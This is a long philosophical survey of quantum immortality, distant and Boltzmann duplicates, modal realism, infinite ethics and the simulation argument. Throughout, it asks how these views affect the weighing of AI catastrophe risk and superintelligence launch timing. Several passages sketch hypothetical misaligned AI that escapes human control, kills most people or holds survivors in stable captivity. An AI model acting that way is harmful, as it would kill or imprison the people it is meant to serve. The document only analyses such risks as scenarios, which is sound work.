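In *You Will Never Die*, Orzel (2011) finds this answer inconsistent. If every possible outcome occurs, there must also be a branch in which Tegmark's brain stays healthy through a remarkable series of coincidences while everyone around him declines. Mallah agrees that fading makes no difference, but he draws the opposite conclusion. The fully conscious branches exist, but their weight keeps shrinking, and he considers that loss to be death.

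### Why an AI catastrophe fails the conditions

*Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004) reprints a cautionary note in which Tegmark lists three conditions for the original thought experiment:

- the random event must be a quantum one, so that both outcomes occur
- death, or at least unconsciousness, must come before the person can become aware of the result
- the event must be virtually certain to kill, and not merely to injure

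An AI catastrophe could easily fail all three. Whether a launch goes wrong may have little to do with quantum chance. If a method for aligning AI is unsound, it is probably unsound in nearly every branch. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% may only be expressing uncertainty about such facts. In that case, there is an 80% chance that nearly all branches are safe and a 20% chance that nearly all end in catastrophe, so she can't assume that she would survive in four-fifths of them.

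AI systems that had escaped human control might also take years to displace humanity, and people would see their deaths coming. Even a sudden attack could follow a period in which the branches had already separated but people didn't yet know which kind of branch they were in. They would then have the same reason to be afraid as someone waiting for a test result.

An AI might also injure or imprison people. For anyone who plans only for the branches in which she is alive, a failed attempt to kill her matters much more than a successful one.

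### Branches as ordinary chances

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (O'Brien 2025) calls those who expect to survive "immortalists" and their opponents "mortalists". The mortalists include the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace, who all work with Everett's theory. They think a person should weigh the branches in which she dies as she would an ordinary chance of dying.

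Carroll points out that many people find the prospect of ceasing to exist upsetting in itself, and that the branches where this happens are as real as any others. He compares surviving in only some branches to an even bet in which a man loses a dollar in one branch and wins a million in another. The loser gets none of the million, because the two are different people once the branches separate. Likewise, a survivor's good fortune doesn't help the versions who die.

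Papineau argues that if a future is valuable because it contains one's experiences, a future without them must be less valuable. He also denies that only experiences matter, since he cares what happens to his garden after he dies. Wallace adds that if the immortalist's point is merely that nobody can experience being dead, it also applies in a single world, where people plainly do die. O'Brien replies that only branching guarantees a survivor to carry on the person's life.

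Mallah objects on physical grounds that belief in quantum immortality requires two assumptions: that consciousness follows a single, randomly selected branch, and that the selection is limited to branches in which it continues. Everett's theory includes no such process. If survivors inherited the consciousness of the dead, an event in one branch would have to affect people in another.

He tests this with a slower version of the thought experiment, in which the victims live for several minutes after the quantum event. Half of the branch weight then contains a dying person, and taking part was obviously a bad idea. The victims' deaths do not change the survivors, who would be in the same condition if the victims had died faster. A faster death therefore can't make the gamble harmless.

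Mallah also asks why people find themselves at ordinary ages. If everyone's conscious life continued forever without losing quantum weight, nearly all of their experience would occur at ages far beyond a normal lifespan. An immortalist can reply that anyone who reaches 3,000 must first be 30. The objection is therefore strongest for people who regard the present moment as a random sample from all the moments of their lives.

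Believers in many worlds who care about everyone can use Mallah's formula:

U = Σ m × q.

The sum covers every person in every branch, where m is the amount of that person's consciousness, which is proportional to branch weight, and q is how good their life is. If everyone dies in 20% of the branch weight, the loss is equivalent to losing 1.6 billion of today's 8 billion people, the same as the expected loss from a 20% risk in a single world. An impartial person who counts branches by weight therefore has no reason to change priorities. Only someone who wanted humanity to survive somewhere, however small the branch, would be much reassured by many worlds.

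### What rejecting the claim costs

O'Brien thinks that mortalists can defend their position, but that doing so has a drawback some of them haven't acknowledged. He targets "austere" believers in many worlds, who accept the universal wavefunction and very little else. He considers only idealised cases in which death leaves no time for uncertainty. His example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches without warning.

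One difficulty concerns what survivors may infer. Papineau denies that surviving long odds would be evidence for many worlds, because the theory predicts that there will be a survivor but doesn't make that survivor any likelier to be me. O'Brien compares this to Roger White's objection to multiverse explanations of the physical constants. Many scientists find it remarkable that the constants allow life, and some suggest that they vary between universes, so that observers inevitably find themselves in a suitable one. White replies that other universes don't make this one any likelier to be suitable. If Papineau's argument works, White's seems to work too, yet Papineau, Wallace and Carroll have all shown sympathy for multiverse explanations.

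The same argument raises a problem for theories of identity. When there is only one survivor, learning that I am the survivor gives me new information only if I could have been the person who died. This is possible on Lewis's account of fission, on which two people shared the same past all along. But then there is a further fact about which of the two I was, and no observation before the branching could reveal it. Believers in many worlds who want to assume as little else as possible usually prefer Parfit's view, on which there is no such fact. Carroll has dismissed the idea of a "mystical essence" that carries a person from moment to moment.

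Mortalists also face a problem if they want to call a believer in quantum immortality irrational for planning only for survival. Wallace has an elaborate proof that rational people should weigh branches by the Born rule, but he admits he has no decisive argument against quantum immortality. O'Brien explains that the proof starts from the outcomes a person values and cannot establish that oblivion is one of them. Mortalists would have to add an objective rule about what people ought to value, which fits poorly with such a sparse picture of reality.

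O'Brien separates the question "What will happen?" from "Where will I find myself?" He compares the second question to a couple's question about what home they could offer a child. In answering it, they rightly ignore the futures in which they have no child. The comparison shows that the second question makes sense, but not that it should guide a dangerous choice. A person deciding whether to risk her life must consider the futures without her, just as a couple deciding whether to have a child must consider the childless futures.

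To show that immortalism might be easier to live with, O'Brien imagines that a new kind of fusion reactor supplies nearly all the world's energy. After more than twenty years, physicists discover that the reactors should be setting off vacuum decay constantly. Everyone ought to have died long ago, and scientists come to agree that people remember surviving only because of many worlds. The mortalists are terrified at first, but nobody can stay terrified for decades in a comfortable and apparently stable world, and a new generation grows up expecting to survive.

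The story plausibly describes how survivors would feel. But people who survived a long series of dangers by luck in a single world would probably relax too, and they would be wrong to think themselves safe. O'Brien concedes that nearly all the future selves of the original mortalists are dead and have no opinion. He replies that if no attitude is objectively correct, there is some reason to favour the one people can live with.

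### How the preference reverses

The following example uses invented numbers. A person chooses between two ways of developing AI. She values a good life afterwards at 100, death at zero and permanent captivity at −1,000. The percentages are branch weights.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Good survival | 40% | 90% |
| Death | 60% | 8% |
| Captivity | 0% | 2% |
| Value, weighing every branch | 40 | 70 |
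| Value, counting only surviving branches | 100 | 76 |

Option B is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000, or 70, to someone who weighs every branch. If she counts only the branches in which she survives, she divides by their total weight of 0.92 and gets about 76. Option A is then worth 100 to her, because everyone who survives it has a good life, so she switches from preferring B to preferring A.

Someone who counts only the branches in which she survives gives no weight to death, so even a tiny chance of bad survival can outweigh a large chance of dying. Suppose a good life is worth 100, death 0 and captivity −1,000. Option A kills her in 99% of the branch weight and gives her a good life in the rest. Option B gives her a good life in 99.9% and captivity in the remaining 0.1%. If she weighs every branch, A is worth 1 and B is worth 98.9. If she counts only the branches in which she survives,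 A is worth 100 and B is still worth 98.9, so she chooses A. She would still choose A if it killed her in a larger share of branches, as long as she survived in some.

A person who is unsure which rule is right could average the two results, weighting each by how probable she thinks its rule is. On the original numbers, she should choose option A only if she gives the immortalist rule a probability above about 56%. Averaging this way requires values under the two rules to be comparable, which is open to dispute.

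The immortalist rule has an equally strange effect on the best date to launch superintelligence. If a person expects to survive both an AI catastrophe and the wait before a launch, neither danger affects when she should want the launch, and only the quality of her life matters. But if she agrees with Tegmark that ageing does kill people, and also believes that an AI catastrophe would meet his conditions, only the danger of waiting remains, so she should want a launch today at almost any risk.

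Acting on the belief that one will always survive in some branch would risk everyone else's lives. *Schrödinger's Rabbits* makes this reasoning look absurd by imagining a network that painlessly destroys the planet as soon as one person is unhappy. If people should expect to experience only the branches in which they survive, the network would guarantee everlasting bliss for everyone. Mallah fears that some people will take such reasoning seriously and harm themselves or others. He reports that the main reason believers give for not acting on it is concern for those left behind.

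### Surviving in ever worse condition

Someone who always survives may not stay healthy. Lewis warned in 2004 that if people can expect to find themselves in a surviving branch, they should also expect to become more and more damaged, and to outlive everyone they love. A person who narrowly escapes death is more likely to be badly hurt than unharmed, and every later escape may leave her worse off. Others have called this prospect "eternal quantum torment".

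*looking for answers about quantum immortality*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes Turchin's summary of three replies from the philosopher István Aranyosi:

- The branching that matters comes before a person loses consciousness, not just before she dies. She should therefore expect to avoid the car altogether, not to be hit and barely survive.
- A badly damaged brain has less capacity to suffer.
- People who emerge from a coma often remember nothing of it, so any suffering may consist of brief moments with no memory to connect them.

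Turchin objects that some terrible conditions leave consciousness intact, including severe depression and complete paralysis.

One participant in the discussion argues that a person is most likely to reach the distant future by the least improbable route. Staying on the verge of death takes new luck every year, while recovering takes it only once. Suppose, for illustration, that each year a dying man dies in 90% of the branch weight, stays close to death in 9% and recovers in 1%, and that recovery lowers his yearly risk of death to 1%. He is then healthy in 10% of the surviving branch weight after one year, 57% after two and 94% after three.

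This reply works only when the bad condition is unstable. A misaligned AI could make captivity stable by feeding its prisoners, treating their illnesses and preventing their escape. Survival in captivity would then not depend on a series of unlikely events, and captivity's share of the total weight of branches in which one survives wouldn't shrink. For people who accept quantum immortality, such an AI could be far worse than one that killed everyone.

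Lenart gives Lewis a more theoretical answer, combining Lewis's view that a person is spread out over time with Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory to decide which branches belong to a person's history. For almost everyone, this excludes the very unlikely branches in which they live endlessly in misery. That is reassuring about torment, but the same reasoning seems to exclude equally unlikely branches in which a person survives happily.

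People can find these ideas frightening. In the LessWrong discussion, Turchin advised anyone who keeps thinking about not existing to seek professional help.

### A digit of pi

Quantum immortality is especially puzzling for an "AI doomer", someone who believes that humanity will survive AI only with extraordinary luck. Turchin and Miller (2025) ask what such a person should expect to cause her survival, and conclude that simple Bayesian reasoning, the usual way to revise probabilities given new evidence, is not enough.

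In the forum version of *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin imagine a woman who guesses the tenth digit of pi before going to sleep. If she is right, she wakes up. If she is wrong, she wakes up only if seven quantum coins all land heads, and otherwise she dies in her sleep. Her guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. But the coins land differently in different branches, while pi is the same in all of them.

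By simple updating, the probability that she guessed correctly, given that she wakes up, is

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) = 93.4%.

If we follow her own path instead, the probability that her guess was right stays at 10%. There is a 90% chance that she guessed wrong, and if quantum immortality is true, she will wake up even then, in a branch with seven heads.

| Why she wakes up | Weight before she sleeps | Simple updating on survival | Following her own path |
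|---|---|---|---|
| Her guess was right | 10% | 93.4% | 10% |
| Seven heads saved her | 0.7% | 6.6% | 90% |

There is no paradox for someone who weighs branches as ordinary chances. She has only a 10.7% chance of waking up, so if she does, she has learned something that makes it more likely she guessed correctly. One commenter points out that if people repeated the experiment many times, friends who checked the survivors' guesses would find about 93% of them correct.

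A believer in quantum immortality is certain that she will wake up, so she learns nothing by waking up. If she will be 93% confident tomorrow in her guess at a digit of pi, she should be 93% confident tonight, and she could discover digits of pi just by risking her life. If she stays at 10%, she has to disregard what her friends would find about the survivors.

Miller and Turchin see three possible responses. She can give up estimating why she will survive, accept that she can predict the digit, or suppose that the luck she needs is already visible in the events around her.

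### Paths and states

The 93% and 10% estimates differ partly because they rest on different views of identity. On the state-based view, a person should treat herself as any one of the minds that are in her present state. On the path-based view, her history also matters, and she can continue only along paths that lead from where she is.

Suppose a machine copies a sleeping man, then copies the copy. Three men wake up with identical memories. On the state-based view, each has an equal claim to be the man who fell asleep, so his chance of waking up as any one of them is one in three. On the path-based view, each copying splits the chance evenly, so he has a one in two chance of waking up as the original and a one in four chance of waking up as each copy.

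One commenter prefers the path-based view because it stops people from changing their chances by making extra copies of themselves at the end of a path. Turchin replies that the view gives identical minds different chances for a reason that examining their present states could not reveal. But he also observes that histories often matter for identity. For example, collectors use a painting's past owners to tell it from a perfect copy.

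### What an AI doomer should expect

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is much less dangerous than she fears, and that otherwise humanity has a 1 in 128 chance of surviving through quantum luck. By simple updating, survivors should be 93% confident that she was wrong about AI. On the path-based view, if she is sure to survive, she should instead expect a 90% chance that she was right and extremely lucky.

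This could affect her reputation and savings. Miller and Turchin suggest that later generations would admire the doomers if humanity had escaped by luck, but consider them foolish if AI had been safe all along. A long-term investment pays off only if someone is left to enjoy it, so investors might plan only for the worlds in which humanity survives. If the doomers are right that AI will soon be very powerful, the best investments for a world where humanity survives by luck could be in companies that build AI.

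But planning for survival is a poor guide to reducing the danger. Suppose that safety work could raise the chance of survival in the dangerous case from one in 128 to ten in 128. The woman's overall chance would rise from 10.7% to 17%. Someone who weighs branches would count this as a gain of more than six percentage points, whereas someone certain of surviving would see no gain in her own chances. It would be a serious mistake to conclude that safety work is unnecessary because survivors will probably find that AI was safe.

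Turchin is more interested in whether signs of future luck might already be visible. Bostrom's term "anthropic shadow" describes how people underestimate past dangers because nobody is left to observe the disasters that killed everyone. Turchin proposes a "future anthropic shadow", in which people find themselves in branches that are already well placed to survive. For example, a war over Taiwan could destroy factories that make advanced chips and slow AI development. If quantum immortality favours histories with long futures, someone who expects AI to cause human extinction might think such a war more likely than it otherwise appears.

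A supporter compares this to a genie who truthfully tells a trader that he will become immortal. The trader should then raise his estimate of anything that would help him survive, including a war that slows AI. But the genie's answer gives the trader new information because it could have been no, whereas on the many-worlds interpretation some branch contains a survivor whether or not there is a war in this one. Turchin admits that he hasn't proved a future anthropic shadow exists, and that it is unclear how branch weight could influence the past.

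Another commenter says that even the ordinary anthropic shadow "isn't a real thing". On this view, a long run of lucky escapes is evidence that something protects people, such as careful engineers, rather than evidence of hidden danger. The commenter compares quantum immortality to a rule that people experience only branches in which nobody gives them a fedora. Someone who has never owned a fedora can't rule this out, but has no reason to believe it. Turchin answers that many worlds already implies that survivors exist, so quantum immortality needs no extra rule. His critics accept that survivors exist but deny that anyone should expect with certainty to be one of them.

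### The last person alive

In a later forum post, Turchin considers what quantum immortality would mean if an AI killed nearly everyone. A lone survivor might wander through the ruins because the AI had broken down or failed to find her. The AI might keep her alive for experiments or as something to bargain with, or it might preserve many people to torture them. In the better outcomes, aliens might rescue her, a friendly AI might recreate her elsewhere, or she might become part of the AI that killed the others.

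He thinks a survivor would probably belong to a fairly large group at first, because large groups contain more people. The group might then shrink quickly, leaving her among the last alive, perhaps badly injured. These scenarios assume that she is already in a branch where the catastrophe has begun.

Before the launch, the woman's prospects depend heavily on the theory of identity. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous in almost every branch, and that only a millionth of the weight would then contain a living version of her. Suppose too that surviving there would be as bad as the captivity in the earlier example. On the path-based view with guaranteed survival, she has a 20% chance of that outcome, so her prospects are worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120. On the state-based view, nearly all the minds that think they are her live in safe branches, so her chance of becoming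 a lone survivor is only about one in four million and her prospects are worth almost 100.

Someone who weighs every branch would value the same prospects at 80, and would gain 1 from lowering the risk by one percentage point. The woman would gain 11 from the same reduction on the path-based view and almost nothing on the state-based view. Belief in quantum immortality can therefore make misaligned AI seem more frightening than death or hardly worth avoiding, depending on which future minds she regards as her own.

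## Arguments from infinite universes and possible worlds

Quantum branching is only one way reality might contain many versions of the same person. If space is infinite, exact copies of everyone alive today probably already exist, whether or not the many-worlds interpretation is true. Some philosophers go further and believe that every way the world could have been is a real world, cut off from ours. On either view, if a woman died in an AI catastrophe, people just like her would live on elsewhere. An impartial person faces a different difficulty, because in a reality that large, every possible good and evil may occur whatever anyone does.

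### Duplicates in a large universe

A human body takes up a limited amount of space, and according to quantum mechanics it can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states. Suppose that each galaxy-sized region of space has some small chance q of containing an exact duplicate of a given person. If the regions are independent, the chance that none of N regions contains one is

(1 − q)^N,

which approaches zero as N grows. If q were one in a million, ten million regions would leave only a 0.005% chance of no duplicate. The real value of q is unimaginably smaller, but infinite space has infinitely many regions. *Forever and Again* quotes Tegmark's estimate that a person's nearest duplicate is about 10^(10^29) metres away. The edge of the observable universe is less than 10^27 metres away.

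An infinite universe could be empty almost everywhere, so duplicates are guaranteed only if matter also starts out in different random arrangements in different places. Tegmark says such variation is a standard prediction of cosmic inflation, the theory that space expanded extremely fast just after the Big Bang. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe the regions where the duplicates would be.

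Versions of a person in different quantum branches share one past up to the moment the branches separate. Distant duplicates have separate pasts that match only by coincidence, and no event in one duplicate's life ever affected the other. Turchin points out that this difference matters for survival. If being the same person only requires having the same information in one's mind, a person could survive as a distant duplicate just as well as in another quantum branch. If it requires an unbroken causal chain, a person might survive in another branch but not as a distant duplicate.

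Distant duplicates do have one advantage over quantum ones. If the method for aligning AI is flawed, nearly all of the woman's quantum duplicates would live with the same flaw. A distant duplicate has to match only the woman herself, not her surroundings, so some live in places where engineers chose a sounder method and the duplicates haven't heard about it.

That doesn't make her safe. Infinitely many of her duplicates would survive, but infinitely many would die as well. If AI is about to kill 20% of the people in exactly her state of mind, and she can't tell which of them she is, she has a 20% chance of being one of the victims. (It takes some care to define a percentage of infinitely many people, because the answer can depend on the order in which one counts them.)

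### Boltzmann duplicates

An infinite future could produce duplicates of people even if space is finite. Loew's *Boltzmannian Immortality* starts from the physics of entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. Entropy almost always rises, so the universe should eventually reach equilibrium, the state of maximum disorder. But Ludwig Boltzmann showed in the nineteenth century that entropy can fall, though this is extremely unlikely. Given endless time, particles in equilibrium should occasionally come together by chance as a piano, a brain or a whole galaxy. Sooner or later they should form what Loew calls a Boltzmann duplicate, an exact duplicate of a person as she was shortly before her death.

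He argues that if surviving death is possible, people almost surely do survive it, as their Boltzmann duplicates. His argument depends on what connection a person must have to someone in the future to survive as them.

| Required link | Does a person survive as a Boltzmann duplicate? |
|---|---|
| Psychological similarity, even by coincidence | Yes |
| Similarity and any causal relation | Yes, by Loew's first argument |
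| Similarity and a reliable causal relation | Yes, by Loew's second argument |
| The causal processes of ordinary life, including a continuing brain | No |

Loew sets aside the last view because it rules out surviving death by definition. His argument depends on the premise that survival needs no ordinary causal route, such as a living brain or a stored record. He doesn't claim that survival needs no causal link at all.

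His first argument is meant to show that a person's present thoughts cause those of her duplicate. He assumes that the laws of physics are deterministic and that any difference in a person's thoughts involves a physical difference. If she had not seen a white light just before she died, the state of the world would have been slightly different then and at every later time. A fluctuation that assembles a person requires an almost impossibly exact arrangement of particles, so even that slight difference would almost certainly have prevented the duplicate from forming. On a common account of causation, her experience of the light is therefore one of the duplicate's causes. Loew accepts that the position of a cup on her desk is a cause of the duplicate in the same way.

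The second argument uses a variant of Parfit's scanner in which the destination of each traveller's replica depends on tiny details, such as the air pressure. A slight change would send the replica to Venus instead of Mars, but it would still arrive somewhere with the traveller's memories. Loew thinks fluctuations are reliable in the same sense. If circumstances had been slightly different, her actual duplicates would never have formed, but others would have formed at other times, and her thoughts would have been among their causes.

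But unlike the scanner, which copies the traveller's memories, a fluctuation copies nothing. Over infinite time, equilibrium produces every possible mind, including those of people who never lived, so the woman would have the same kinds of duplicates even if she had never been born. Loew replies that this doesn't matter, because if a second replica of the traveller happened to form by chance, it would not stop her from surviving as the one the scanner produced. That is true, but the traveller would still have the replica built from her scan if the chance one had never formed, whereas the woman has only chance duplicates.

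Loew's list omits the view that someone survives the destruction of her brain if a record preserves the details of her mind and somebody uses it to restore her. On this view, people could survive death as uploads or from backups, but not as Boltzmann duplicates. It may then be possible to survive death even though hardly anyone does.

Loew also answers standard objections. Supporters of biological accounts say that the duplicate would be a different organism. He replies that they too must decide which causal links an organism needs to survive, and that the same options are open to them. Others say that a creature formed by chance could not remember Paris, having no connection with the city. Loew compares the creature to someone who reads a name on an ancient vase and forms a belief about the right pharaoh, despite a long and improbable chain of causes. But the vase still carries the name,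 whereas every readable trace of the woman has disappeared by the time a duplicate forms. If several duplicates exist at once, Loew treats the case as fission and accepts Parfit's view that survival doesn't require identity.

The physics is uncertain too. Loew supports his account with a passage from a book by Sean Carroll, but Carroll later argued with two colleagues that empty space of the expected kind might not fluctuate in this way. The theory also undermines its own evidence. If lone brains with false memories vastly outnumber ordinary people, anyone who remembers learning physics has reason to suspect that they are such a brain and never learned it.

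Even if Loew is right, this is a poor kind of immortality. He concedes that most Boltzmann duplicates would be alone in empty space and soon die, although a few would have whole galaxies around them. The duplicates would form whether a woman died in an AI catastrophe or of old age. Her choices about AI therefore can't improve this part of her future, but they can affect whether she gets her next 40 years with the people she knows.

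### A last defence against catastrophe

Turchin combines these ideas with quantum immortality and calls the result "multiverse immortality". A person has it if every moment of their experience has a next moment somewhere, whether in a later age, a distant region or another branch. This requires a huge universe, a theory of identity that counts a person's copies as that person, and enough variety that an escape from any danger exists somewhere.

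He calls multiverse immortality "Plan D" for living forever. Plan A is to stay alive until a beneficial AI can cure ageing, Plan B is cryonics, and Plan C is for a future AI to rebuild people from records of their lives. If all three fail, the size of reality might still allow people to survive, so he describes Plan D as the last line of defence against existential risks.

Turchin suggests a probability of about 50% that some form of it is real. He pairs three theories of identity with three theories about the size of the universe and finds that two-thirds of the combinations allow it. He admits that his numbers are arbitrary, and that share is little evidence of how likely any combination is.

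He advises making good forms of survival more common among the possible ones. Suppose a woman's frozen brain has a 1% chance of being revived, and she could otherwise survive only through a one-in-a-million coincidence. If she expects to survive somehow, she should be more than 99.9% confident that cryonics will be the reason. But a misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably leave nobody to maintain the freezers, so cryonics protects her less against AI than against cancer.

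Multiverse immortality also reassures only the person who believes in it. It doesn't make an AI launch any safer, and her friends would still see her die. Someone who cares about everyone now alive gains little from it unless the same theory of identity is true of all of them, and even then the world they lived in would be gone.

### Does an identical copy add anything?

These arguments assume that a duplicate's survival can make up for a death. A stronger claim is that exact duplicates share a single experience, so losing one of them loses nothing. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. He calls the view that they produce two identical experiences Duplication, and the view that they produce only one Unification. He separates this question from personal identity, since one person might have two identical experiences at once.

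Bostrom thinks Duplication is right, partly because Unification implies that making an exact copy of the brain of someone in agony adds no pain to the world. An infinite universe already contains every possible brain state, so if Unification were true, torture would never add any pain either, and an AI that killed everyone on Earth would not remove any experience from reality. Bostrom finds it much more reasonable to reject Unification than to conclude that nobody can affect what anyone feels.

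Unification would also undermine science. In an infinite universe, a few astronomers will measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 3.1 degrees above absolute zero, when it is really 2.7. Normally their mistake doesn't matter, because far more astronomers get the right answer. But if identical experiences count only once, there are about as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, and a measurement no longer gives a reason to believe either figure.

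Defenders of Duplication have to explain when a second experience begins. Bostrom imagines engineers splitting the wires of a conscious computer lengthwise and putting insulation between the halves. Once the insulation is complete, the two halves of the computer can respond differently to different inputs, so he counts two minds. He argues that the number of experiences might not be a whole number if the insulation covers only part of the computer or works only some of the time.

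A supporter of what *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* calls the "Ignore-Copies view" would say that such cases show there is no definite number of copies, so their number can't matter. The post describes a tension between this view and quantum mechanics. It uses the example of a hypothetical theory on which one outcome is twice as likely as another because twice as many copies of a person experience it. If the number of copies didn't matter, it would be hard to see why anyone should care more about the likelier outcome.

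### Backups and copies elsewhere

Even people who accept Duplication may not value every copy equally. Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, imagines 100 identical simulations of our whole world, which run in perfect step and never interact. The organisation that runs them is short of money and offers the inhabitants a choice:

- Option A shuts down 99 simulations and keeps one running for certain.
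- Option B takes a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 running and a 99% chance of losing them all.

Both options leave one simulation running on average, so a utilitarian who counts every copy in full should be indifferent. Wei Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would too. He attributes this to an intuition that extra identical copies add little as long as one survives. Some commenters on his post disagreed. One chose B because 99 worlds are certain to be destroyed under A, while B gives everyone the same chance.

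A preference for A doesn't show that extra copies are worthless, since people might just dislike all-or-nothing gambles. One commenter tested this by supposing that somebody else was already running another 50 copies whose future was secure. If all that matters is that one copy survives, it shouldn't matter whether the organisation chooses A, chooses B, or switches off all its servers and spends the money on a party. The commenter came to accept indifference between A and B but still thought both were better than the party, which implies that the copies have value even when others like them are safe elsewhere.

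In a forum poll, *What value extra copies?*, Roko asked readers how long they would dig a trench with a pickaxe to create a copy of themselves that they could never interact with. Roko reported in a follow-up post, *MWI, copies and probability*, that the overwhelming opinion was that such copies had little value. Several readers distinguished backups from other copies. One said that people normally make a copy to guard against losing the original. Another thought a copy in a neighbouring galaxy might be useful if radiation from an exploding star destroyed this one. These comments came from volunteers on one website, so they show that some people make the distinction but not how common it is.

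The distinction makes sense if people want a copy for what it can do. A backup can be restored, return to its family and finish its work. If each of three backups has an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, explores whether someone could survive forever by continuing to make copies. But a misaligned AI could destroy every backup on Earth at once. A duplicate far beyond the observable universe would be safe from that AI, but nobody here could ever restore it.

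Wei Dai finds it harder to explain why people treat quantum branches differently from distant copies. In a comment on Roko's follow-up, he lists three common intuitions that can't all be right: that copies in other branches matter, that copies elsewhere in space don't, and that the two should matter equally. Believers in quantum immortality give up the first, and Roko gives up the second. Someone who thinks survival requires a causal link can give up the third, because the people in her future branches will be causally linked to her present self and her distant duplicates won't.

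### Lewis's possible worlds

A copy in another possible world is even more remote than one beyond the observable universe, because the two worlds share no space or time. Philosophers often use possible worlds to explain what could have happened. Most treat these worlds as a useful way of speaking, but David Lewis thought they were real. According to his modal realism, every way a world could be is a way that some world is. Other worlds contain people and planets as real as ours, but nothing in one world can affect another. People call their own world "actual" just as they call their own location "here". The encyclopaedia article *Modal realism* quotes Lewis admitting that he didn't know how many worlds there were or how to find out.

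On Lewis's theory, nobody lives in more than one world. If a man narrowly lost an election, he could have won it because a counterpart, someone very like him in another world, did win. The philosopher Saul Kripke objected that the loser wouldn't care about the success of somebody else who resembled him. Lewis answered that the loser himself could have won, and that the counterpart's victory only explains what "could have won" means.

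If AI kills a woman, modal realism therefore does not make her death any less bad for her. Her surviving counterparts make it true that she could have survived, but that possibility is part of what makes her death a loss. Lewis also held that the stages of a person's life must be causally connected, and worlds cannot causally affect one another. Wei Dai notes that people believe less strongly in survival through quantum branches than through ordinary copies, and less strongly still in survival through possible worlds.

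Robert Adams raised a more serious moral problem in *Theories of Actuality* (1974). If all possible worlds are equally real, every possible evil occurs in one of them. A person who prevents a murder here doesn't reduce the number of murders across all worlds, because the collection of worlds could not have been different. Adams asked what would then be wrong with causing an evil that would happen somewhere anyway.

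Lewis replied in section 2.6 of *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that we care about the people around us, our own world and what we ourselves do, not only about the total amount of good and evil. Someone who commits a murder makes himself a murderer, and the existence of murderers in other worlds whom he can't control is no excuse. Modal realism threatens only a morality that aims to improve the sum over all worlds. Lewis thought this was an invention of philosophers that ordinary morality could do without.

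An impartial person can accept most of this reply without favouring her friends. She can give equal weight to everyone whose welfare her choices might affect, which excludes people in other worlds only because she can't affect them. Extinction from misaligned AI would still be terrible by that standard. If she instead added up welfare over all worlds, she would have no reason to prevent extinction or even to treat a headache.

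### Infinite ethics

Impartial concern faces the same problem in a single infinite universe. If infinitely many people have good lives, adding or removing eight billion of them leaves an infinite total of the same size. If infinitely many people also have bad lives, there may be no definite total. Suppose each good life is worth 1 and each bad life −1. Counting one good life, then one bad life, and so on gives a running total that never rises above 1, while counting two good lives for every bad one gives a total that grows forever, even though both orders eventually include everyone.

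Even a 1% chance that the universe contains infinitely many good lives and no bad ones makes the expected total value infinite, whether or not AI destroys humanity. Bostrom calls the threat that every act would then be equally good "infinitarian paralysis". His calculation in *Astronomical Waste* avoids this problem only because he left out infinite populations.

One proposed fix compares outcomes person by person. If an act makes someone better off and nobody worse off, the outcome is better, however many other people exist. Under this rule, a catastrophe that harms everyone on Earth and changes nothing elsewhere makes the outcome worse. But the rule doesn't rank the outcomes when launching superintelligence would help an old man and harm a young woman, or when different launch dates would lead to different people being born.

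In *Infinite Value and Finitely Additive Value Theory* (1997), Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed comparing outcomes within larger and larger regions. By this method, humanity's extinction makes the universe worse if it lowers the total by eight billion good lives in every sphere large enough to include the Earth, even though the universe contains infinite value with or without us. The drawback is that if there are infinitely many happy and unhappy people, moving them to new places could change the ranking of two outcomes without making anybody better or worse off.

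Other mathematicians and philosophers use hyperreal numbers, in which adding 1 to an infinite number makes it larger. The loss of eight billion lives then lowers an infinite total. However, the total depends on the order in which one adds up the lives. It also depends on which version of the number system one uses, a technical choice with no moral meaning. Averaging avoids infinite numbers, but if there are infinitely many people, the extinction of eight billion on one planet doesn't change the average.

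Discounting distant people can also produce a finite total, but then two people with the same pain no longer count equally. An impartial person would probably prefer to count only the difference her acts can make. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a spaceship that leaves today can reach only a limited region, however long it travels. If her choices affect a finite number of people, the earlier impartial calculations still work.

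The stakes of her choice may still be infinite. Infinitely many exact duplicates of her would make the same choice for the same reasons, and some decision theorists think she should consider the results of their choices even though she doesn't cause them. On that view, if her duplicates face the same kind of launch, the harm she should count against a reckless choice is infinite. But the choice that is better on Earth is usually also better where each duplicate lives.

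A small chance of creating infinite value is more troublesome. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a successful civilisation could find a way to support happy lives forever. If she multiplies values by probabilities, even a tiny reduction in the probability of catastrophe is worth more than any finite number of lives lost while waiting for a safer launch. But if there is also some chance that superintelligence would create endless suffering, she has to compare an infinite gain with an infinite loss, and she can't work out which is larger by multiplying.

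## Arguments from the chance that we are simulated

Calculations about humanity's long future assume that such a future is possible. If our world is a computer simulation, we may have no distant future to protect, and whoever runs the simulation could end our lives before any AI did.

### Three alternatives

In 2003 Bostrom published an argument for taking this possibility seriously. An ancestor simulation is a detailed computer simulation of an earlier period of history, with conscious inhabitants. A "posthuman" civilisation has the technology to run huge numbers of them. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, restates his conclusion that at least one of these claims is true:

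- humanity will very probably die out before it becomes posthuman
- posthuman civilisations hardly ever run many simulations of their own history
- we almost certainly live in a simulation

The argument works by counting people. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that become posthuman, g the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, and n the average number of simulations each of these runs. If every simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the share of people who live in simulations is

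f × g × n / (f × g × n + 1).

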